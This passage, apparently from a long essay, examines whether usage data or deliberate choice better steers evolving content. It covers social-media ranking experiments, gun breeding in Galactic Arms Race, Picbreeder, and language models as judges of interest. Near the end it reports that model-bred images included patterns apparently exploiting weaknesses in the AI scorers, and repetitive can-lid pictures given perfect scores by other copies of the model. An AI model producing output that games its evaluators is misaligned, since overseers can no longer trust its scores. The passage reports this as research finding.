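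Across all tweets, however, people wanted the ranked ones slightly more than the latest ones, and the ranked tweets made them somewhat happier as well as angrier. The audit covers only about two weeks, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit is good evidence that use and stated wishes diverged on one important subject, but it doesn't show that the ranking served people badly overall.

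Asking people has its own drawbacks. Milli and colleagues took the roughly twenty tweets each person had judged and simulated a feed of the ten they most wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it removed tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents were about as common as before. People might defend that selection as their honest preference, and they might also be embarrassed to see it described this way. Because each person had only about twenty tweets to choose from, the simulation couldn't show whether they would have welcomed civil tweets from the other side.

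*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) was a larger experiment that used a browser extension to test new rankings of Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Some participants kept the usual ranking. The others got one of five alternatives, with changes such as raising compassionate or well-reasoned posts, lowering insults, or adding news from reliable sources.

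On average, the alternatives reduced daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased use of X by 0.32 minutes, so X's own ranking had not been producing as much use as possible. The alternatives also narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) had earlier reported a change of 2.1 points in ten days on X.

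Yet people reported slightly worse experiences with the new rankings, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline came mainly from the ranking that added news and the one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news is unpleasant to read, and that these rankings may have replaced posts people valued. These effects are small, and the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on phones. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that moving away from engagement automatically gives people what they want, since a ranking can make people a little less hostile and keep them on X a little longer without their enjoying it more.

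### How a 20% difference takes over

The argument also assumes that copying in proportion to use preserves people's choices. This is true for a single generation, since if a tenth of all use goes to one kind of gun, about a tenth of the offspring will be of that kind. But small differences in use compound over many generations.

Suppose a type makes up 1% of the population, and people use each copy of it 20% more than a copy of anything else. If its current share is s, its share of the next generation is 1.2s/(1 + 0.2s), so the ratio of this type to all the others grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation. The ratio starts at 1 to 99, and after 20 generations it has grown by a factor of 1.2²⁰, or about 38.

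| Generation | Share of the population |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 6% |
| 20 | 28% |
| 30 | 71% |
| 40 | 94% |

If people use one type of content 20% more than the others because they like it, selection is working well. But the extra use could just as easily come from a gun that needs more shots to do its job, or from a flower that appears first in a list. Whatever the reason, the type spreads at the same rate, and by generation 40 people have little else to choose from.

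Biases don't matter as long as people's preferences are stronger, but the type favored by the stronger influence eventually makes up nearly all of the content. Suppose that two types start out equally common, and people use one 10% more than average because they love it and the other 20% more because it is convenient. After 40 generations, the convenient type will outnumber the loved one by about 32 to 1. If people used the loved type 30% more than average instead of 10%, it would outnumber the convenient one by about 25 to 1. Whoever runs the system can't tell from the result whether a type became common because people love it or because it is convenient.

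Some tastes belong to particular people. If a tenth of the players on a server fire only spiral guns, nobody else fires them, and all players have equal weight, about a tenth of the bred offspring will still be spiral guns however long the game runs. The danger is greatest for small advantages that show up in most people's use.

Mutation slows the takeover because some of a type's offspring become other types. If 5% do so each generation and nothing changes into the type, it makes up 12% of the population after 20 generations and 51% after 40, then levels off at 70%. If more than a sixth of its offspring change, a 20% advantage isn't enough for it to spread.

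Random arrivals have a stronger effect. Suppose a fifth of every generation comes from outside, and the type makes up 1% of these arrivals. With a 20% advantage, it will level off at about 4% of the population. If people use it twice as much as its rivals, it will still reach about 61%. A steady supply of newcomers therefore holds back weak biases but not strong preferences. It also holds back weak preferences, so a design that people like slightly more than the others will never become common.

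Decay is of limited help. If every item's recorded use fades at the same rate, the ratio between two items stays at 1.2. If only idle items lose fitness, as in Galactic Arms Race, the gap between them can widen. Decay is useful when the cause of a bias disappears. If a wave of enemies makes one type of gun necessary for 20 generations and then goes away, decay will remove the type's lead in fitness, but the type will still make up 28% of the population. That share will fall only if people now use the type less than the others, or if mutation and new arrivals dilute it.

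What people see can also change what they choose later. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and had no significant effect on well-being. It also made some of their political views more conservative. At the end, 11.7% of those who switched followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. Only 556 people in this comparison shared the list of accounts they followed, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

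Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to people continuing to follow accounts they had followed while the algorithm was on. The posts they then saw in the chronological feed were in a sense their own selection, but the earlier ranking had helped produce it. A preference formed this way can still be real, as when a player tries a spiral gun by chance and comes to love it. But people's current use of what a program gave them doesn't confirm that its past selections were good.

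### Who takes part for free

Usage signals are easy to collect. Picking parents for the next generation by hand is tiring, and most people never answer surveys. Platforms also rarely have many explicit judgments, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge. Selecting by use also takes in the opinions of busy, shy and indifferent people who would otherwise have no influence.

Usage data covers only people who use the thing, and gives more weight to those who use it most. In the study by Bursztyn and colleagues, 83% of the students who didn't use TikTok would have paid something to have every participant at their university stop using it for four weeks, a larger share than among users. TikTok's usage data couldn't reflect these students' objections. The guns in a space shooter can evolve without input from people who dislike space shooters, but leaving out non-users matters more when a product affects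 them.

People may also change how they use a system when they learn how it interprets their behaviour. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, had 750 people listen to songs on a custom music player. In the second of two sessions, the researchers gave participants different descriptions of how the player learned their tastes. Those told that it relied mainly on likes and dislikes used these buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it relied mainly on listening time. Half of the participants also expected personal recommendations at the end, which changed their behaviour too.

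Nearly half of the participants reported steering what their own apps showed them in everyday life. Some used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods, and some ignored things they liked to avoid getting too many of them. This can be rational. Suppose a song would give someone 3 points of enjoyment, but playing it would make the program replace ten later songs worth 2 points each with songs like it worth 1 each. The listener would gain 3 points from playing the song but lose 10 on the later ones. If they skip it, a program that treats skipping as dislike will wrongly conclude that they don't like the song.

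Knowing how the system works thus gives people more control and makes their behaviour harder to interpret. A listener who presses "like" as an instruction gives the program useful information, which is probably closer to what they would endorse. But giving instructions takes thought, and a listener who skips a song to steer the program misses the pleasure of hearing it. The more people direct the system on purpose, the less of this information they provide without extra effort.

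### Influence without knowledge

People can direct how something changes without knowing that they are influencing it, as animal breeding shows. In *The Origin of Species by means of Natural Selection*, Darwin distinguishes "methodical" selection, in which a breeder sets out to create a new strain, from "unconscious" selection, in which people just breed from their best animals. A man who keeps pointers, for example, breeds from his best dogs without meaning to alter the breed. Darwin also describes two flocks of Leicester sheep from the same stock that became distinct strains after more than fifty years of pure breeding by separate owners. Neither owner could have expected this result or even wished for it.

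These breeders caused the changes, and they may have been pleased with their sheep. Players can likewise change a game's guns in ways they would endorse, without ever learning that they did. If human direction depends only on results, people don't have to be aware that they are directing anything.

Awareness of the selection matters when the results are bad. The owner of the pointers knows that he is breeding dogs, so if he dislikes a litter he can choose different parents. A player who doesn't know that firing breeds guns may get sick of wide sprays but keep firing them at every swarm of enemies, which produces more. Players can leave the new guns behind, which helps, but they can't trace the problem to their own firing. People ordinarily take noticing and correcting mistakes to be a large part of directing something, and unaware players can only partly do this.

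The economist James Buchanan compared buying with voting in a 1954 article quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2014). A buyer alone is responsible for the choice, bears a cost and receives a tangible benefit, while a voter normally has no certain, immediate benefit and no clear cost. Buchanan therefore expected buyers to weigh their alternatives more carefully than voters.

Firing a gun resembles buying in some ways. The player gets an immediate result, gives up the chance to fire another gun, and can't abstain in the middle of a fight, so players have a good reason to choose the right gun for the next few seconds. But firing also works like a small vote on which guns everyone will find later, and players who don't know this have no reason to consider it.

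Similarly, someone who buys rye bread makes it slightly more likely that the baker will bake rye tomorrow. Few shoppers think of this as they pay, and nobody concludes that the baker has tricked them. This is the best defence of letting people influence a system without being aware of it. It works well where people can see what is on offer, refuse it and go elsewhere, but less well for a chatbot whose manner changes from week to week or a feed that never shows the rejected alternatives.

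Voting, unlike buying, also lets people support a rule for everyone that they wouldn't follow alone. In the TikTok study, the students wanted to be paid $55 to leave the app on their own, but they would pay $24 for everyone to leave together. Data on their use of the app would have reflected only their preference as individuals.

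## Designs that give people more deliberate control

Some designs make sure people know what they are breeding by letting them pick the parents of new content or edit it by hand. Others train a program to judge content for them, which saves effort but brings back some of the guesswork about what they want.

### Picbreeder

Picbreeder opened in August 2007 and let anyone breed pictures. A visitor sees 15 images and picks one or more as parents of the next generation. If the results are disappointing, the visitor can go back a step, ask for different offspring, or change how strongly the program mutates them. Once the visitor publishes a picture, anyone else can branch from it, which means continuing its evolution while the original stays on the site.

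In three years, people using *Picbreeder* made over 155,000 selections and published more than 7,500 images, including 827 from the research team (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011). About 88% of the images branched from an earlier one. People typically evolved an image for 20 generations before publishing it, but the average image had 151 generations behind it, counting the sessions that produced its ancestors. Branching therefore let images evolve past the point where one person would usually tire, without a program having to guess what anyone liked.

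Picbreeder also avoids a weakness of voting. The Living Image Project, a website from the same period, had everyone vote on one shared set of pictures and bred a new set after every 300 votes. In 14 months it collected 8,346 votes and produced only 25 generations, and voters with different tastes could cancel each other out. On Picbreeder, someone who wants a face and someone who wants a spaceship can start from the same picture and breed it in different directions. The site keeps every published image, so neither line dies out when its breeder leaves, as a rare type of gun can in Galactic Arms Race.

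Secretan and colleagues also evolved pictures by random selection, the kind of control missing from the tests of Galactic Arms Race. After similar numbers of generations, these pictures didn't look like anything in particular, while Picbreeder's users had bred recognisable faces, animals and landscapes. The researchers chose the examples and judged them by eye, but the comparison is good evidence that people's choices guided the search.

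There is less evidence that long lineages made the pictures better. The 763 top-rated images averaged 154 generations, compared with 151 for all images, and the correlation between an image's rating and its number of generations was only 0.088. Although 98% of the top-rated images had taken more than 20 generations, this is weak evidence because at least half of all the images had taken 135 or more.

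This control required attention that most visitors didn't give. The site had over 85,000 visits in those three years, so people averaged fewer than two selections per visit. Players of Galactic Arms Race, by contrast, fired millions of shots in two months. The ten users who published the most, about 2% of those registered, made over half of the top-rated images, and one person published more than 2,500 pictures. The team added a way to start breeding immediately and publish anonymously, but anonymous visitors contributed only 15.5% of the images.

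In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley reported that the site had almost 10,000 images and over 1,000 users after seven years, so it had gained fewer than 2,500 images in the last four years, after more than 7,500 in the first three. Breeding pictures well also takes some skill. Picbreeder's current website advises users to think about how shapes are related, and suggests a pair of binoculars as a starting point for a face, because the two circles can become eyes. Breeding pictures is much more deliberate than firing a favourite gun, but relatively few people seem to want to do it for long.

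### Ratings, popularity and Maven

Picbreeder still had popularity effects. Its front page displayed the top-rated and most-branched images, along with some random ones. On average, a top-rated image had 0.37 offspring that became top-rated, compared with 0.09 for images in general. Secretan and colleagues see this as a reason to promote promising images. But about four times as many users branched from each top-rated image on average (1.09, against 0.27), so the extra attention could account for the whole difference. Most top-rated images had parents that were not top-rated, which is a good reason to keep unpopular images.

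Stanley, who supervised the Picbreeder team and helped create Galactic Arms Race and Petalz, later co-founded Maven, a social network without likes or follower counts. Leaving these out removes a public score that people might chase and gives them less reason to look at a post just because others have. This could weaken the advantage of already being popular.

Removing likes and follower counts doesn't by itself give people more control, because something still has to decide which posts they see. If a program chooses posts by measuring how long people read or how often they reply, their usage still steers it, and they have lost the like button, which some of them may have used deliberately. A fair test would randomly give some users a version with likes and follower counts and others a version without them, then ask both groups what they thought of the posts they had seen.

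### Choosing inside a game

People visit the Picbreeder website to breed pictures. In *Infinite Art Gallery*, a 2019 game by Hollingsworth and Schrum, they choose which art to breed as they move between rooms. The player stands in a square room with a painting on each wall and a sculpture in each corner. Walking through a painting leads to a new room, where three walls have mutated versions of that painting and the fourth has a door back. Clicking on a sculpture before leaving makes it the parent of the sculptures in the next room. Players can also save up to nine paintings and hang them again later.

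Having players choose a parent by going through a painting addresses both the tedium of judging screen after screen and the problem of players not knowing what their actions do. But going through a painting is also the only way to see a new room, so players who just want to keep moving still have to choose a parent. The door back helps by letting players undo a choice they regret.

Thirty students and staff at Southwestern University in Texas played for 20 minutes and rated their enjoyment in a questionnaire at 4.2 out of 5 on average. They rated how much their choices influenced the art at 4.36 for paintings but only 3.06 for sculptures, although the mutations worked the same way. One likely reason is that each sculpture has room for only 250 blocks, and a block appears only when the network's output for that position passes a threshold. A mutation can therefore change the output everywhere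 without adding or removing a block. Players also couldn't save sculptures, and they rated the ability to save paintings highly.

These answers measure how much control people felt they had. The researchers had told players that their selections would generate new art, which may have raised the ratings, and there was no comparison game. Hollingsworth and Schrum could have tested for real control by giving half the players a version in which each new room contained offspring of a randomly chosen painting. If those players also gave a rating above 4, the ratings would be weak evidence that the game gave people control. Many players wanted to learn how to manipulate the art more precisely, so even those who felt in control may have found choosing a door imprecise.

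In *Artefacts* (2016), a game that resembles the building game Minecraft, players breed three-dimensional blocks, build larger structures from them, and continue evolving blocks that others have made. Building gives players a reason to choose one block over another. For example, a player who needs a curved piece for a roof can see whether a block fits. In playtests of three versions, players generally enjoyed the game and discovered a wide variety of objects. These results don't show whether players got closer to what they wanted than they would have by picking from random blocks.

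The evidence that branching helps is somewhat better for tasks where success doesn't depend on taste. In *Collaborative interactive evolution in minecraft*, people working online evolved behaviours for getting through a maze, and could continue from each other's results. Together they solved the maze, which is difficult for one person.

### Adjusting a weapon by hand

A record of shots can show that a player uses a gun, but not what the player would change about it. The Weapons Lab in Galactic Arms Race lets players make that change themselves. As Hastings and Stanley describe it, the lab displays the gun's network beside a list of its connections, with arrows for raising or lowering each weight. The player can fire the altered gun immediately to see the effect.

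A player who wants a weaving shot to bend more tightly can raise one weight, instead of firing the gun for hours and hoping for the right mutation. Players can't add or remove connections or change the function a node applies. The designers wanted people to keep looking for new guns, so they left the larger changes to evolution.

Saved changes enter the shared gene pool, so other players may find descendants of an edited gun. But fitness still depends on firing, so a gun that a player edits carefully and then rarely fires will leave almost no descendants. Players can therefore change what a gun does without controlling how many guns like it other people will find.

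In the examples Hastings and Stanley give, edits usually preserved a gun's overall theme. They present the lab as a proof of concept and report no player study, so it is unclear whether players would find it rewarding or frustrating.

The answer probably depends on whether individual weights do anything a player can understand. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, a 2026 web page with interactive examples, compares three networks that each draw a skull. In the one bred by Picbreeder's users, single weights control recognisable features, such as opening the mouth or winking an eye. In a network that a standard training method fitted to the picture, changing a single weight wrecks the skull. A third network, bred by an AI model, falls in between. One skull of each kind is very little evidence, but if guns behave similarly, breeding by people may also make content easier for people to edit.

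### Training a program to choose

A program can learn from some of a person's choices and make the rest itself, so the person doesn't have to judge every generation. *FEFFuL* (Brandizzi, Fanti and colleagues, 2021) did this with small Minecraft structures. The person looked at up to 24 structures at a time and marked the interesting ones. These choices trained a neural network to predict which new structures the person would mark.

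The network then took over the judging for several generations before the program asked the person to judge again. The program added the new answers to the training data and retrained the network. The network could resume only if its predictions were accurate enough on structures it hadn't trained on. These checks matter because evolution keeps producing new kinds of structure and people's tastes change, as when someone who first liked plain towers gets tired of them.

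Of 100 generations, the person judged 29, mostly near the beginning, and the network judged the other 71. At two to three minutes per generation, this saved the person roughly two and a half to three and a half hours. The person still judged more generations than Takagi's usual limit of 20.

The network's accuracy on unseen structures stayed above 80%, but that is hard to judge. If a person likes four structures out of 24, a network that rejects everything is right 83% of the time. Brandizzi and colleagues balanced liked and disliked structures before training, which reduces this concern, but they don't give the balance in the test data. Another measure of the network's error on unseen structures got worse during training, a sign that it was partly memorising examples. The experiment also didn't test whether the person liked the final structures as much as ones they would have bred without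 help.

The same schedule could improve a system that relies on usage. A game could usually breed guns according to how often players fire them, and occasionally ask players to choose between two of the offspring. If players kept rejecting the offspring of the most-fired guns, the designers would know that firing was no longer a good guide to what players like. A few questions an hour would interrupt play much less than asking about every gun.

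### Borrowing a sense of what is interesting

Language models are trained on a great deal of text in which people describe what interests and bores them. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to choose tasks for an AI agent learning to play a simplified version of Minecraft. The available tasks included 15 that the researchers considered interesting, 90 dull variations, such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 that were impossible for the agent.

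One version of the program favoured tasks on which the agent's success rate was changing. This avoided the impossible tasks but wasted practice on the dull ones. A second version also used the language model to judge which tasks were interesting, and made the agent a thousand times less likely to practise the rest. With this filter the agent learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks instead of nine, and 82 tasks in total instead of 55.

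A search can produce endless variations without producing anything worth having. The filter addresses this problem, which decay and random newcomers don't solve. However, the researchers decided which tasks were interesting and then found that the model agreed with them. Most people would probably also agree that collecting seven pieces of wood is much like collecting one. The experiment doesn't show how the model would judge two guns that different players love for different reasons.

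*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to a program that writes its own tasks, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. A language model proposes a task and writes the code for it, and a second check compares the task with similar earlier ones and discards it if it isn't interestingly new. Removing the requests for interesting tasks and the second check made the tasks significantly less varied. The team also reported more progress with the full system, but a language model decided which tasks counted as interesting for that measure, so the result is partly circular. In a separate study, the team asked 50 people whether the agent had completed its tasks, not whether the tasks were interesting, and their answers matched the program's 72.7% of the time.

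### Do the models like what people like?

Language models can predict the average person's taste quite well. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people and 12 models to rate how interesting some mathematics problems were. The squared correlation between people's average ratings and a model's ranged from 0.48 to 0.78, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was 0.72 between two random halves of the people, so the best models predicted the average about as well as another group of people would. There were only 18 problems, and one of them was "What is 28 + 13?", so some of the agreement was probably easy to reach.

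The models were much worse at reproducing the range of opinion. Suppose half of a group rates a problem 20 out of 100 and the other half rates it 80. A model that always answers 50 gets the average right but matches nobody. Mishra and colleagues measured this mismatch as the average number of points by which ratings would have to move to turn one set into the other, which is 30 in this example. Two halves of the people differed from each other by 9.5 points, the best model differed from people by 12.4, and most models differed by more than 18. Combining the answers of four models reduced the difference to 9.1.

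In Galactic Arms Race, the roulette wheel gives a proportionate share of the offspring to guns that only a minority of players like. If a program that breeds content relied on a model of only the average taste, it would favour whatever most people find fairly good, and guns that a few people adore would die out. Pooling several models might prevent some of this, although Mishra and colleagues tested the idea on ratings, not on evolving content.

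Agreement also fell when models generated the problems. The best model's ratings of these problems had a correlation of only 0.34 with people's (R² = 0.11), which could be due to chance. Only 30 people rated the new problems, so noise may explain part of the drop. But the drop is a serious concern for evolutionary systems, because a successful search will soon produce things unlike anything in the judging model's training data. Brandizzi and colleagues' solution of going back to the person seems sensible here too.

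Simple questions can make a model's judgments look closer to people's than they are. In *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025), GPT-4o's judgments of whether an image was interesting largely matched people's, but both labeled almost every image interesting. Two judges who each say yes at random 95% of the time will agree on about 90% of images. In Miyazaki and colleagues' study, students evolved simulated creatures by choosing between two at a time, and the model's agreement with their choices was close to chance.

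*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* reports the most direct test of a model as a breeder, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro used Picbreeder's controls. In each run, the model completed 2,000 breeding sessions, choosing parents for 20 generations before publishing a picture. The researchers then used other AI models to score how closely the pictures resembled 1,824 named things and how varied they were, with higher scores being better.

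| Who chose the parents | Resemblance to named things | Variety of appearance | Variety of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picbreeder's users | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| One model | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| The model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

The single model made more recognisable pictures than random choice, but they were hardly more varied. Giving the model a different personality in each session, drawn from a list of 1,000, brought its scores close to those of Picbreeder's users, and slightly higher for descriptions. However, between 10% and 20% of those pictures were busy patterns that people can't make sense of. The team suspects that these patterns exploit weaknesses in the model, much as some images fool a network into seeing an object that isn't there. No people rated the pictures, so the scores don't show whether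 anyone would prefer the model's collection.

The model also kept returning to the same kinds of picture. When it could see its last ten steps, it published many nearly identical pictures of soda-can lids. In one run, all the top-rated pictures were can lids with perfect scores from other copies of the model. Human players would probably have tired of them much sooner.
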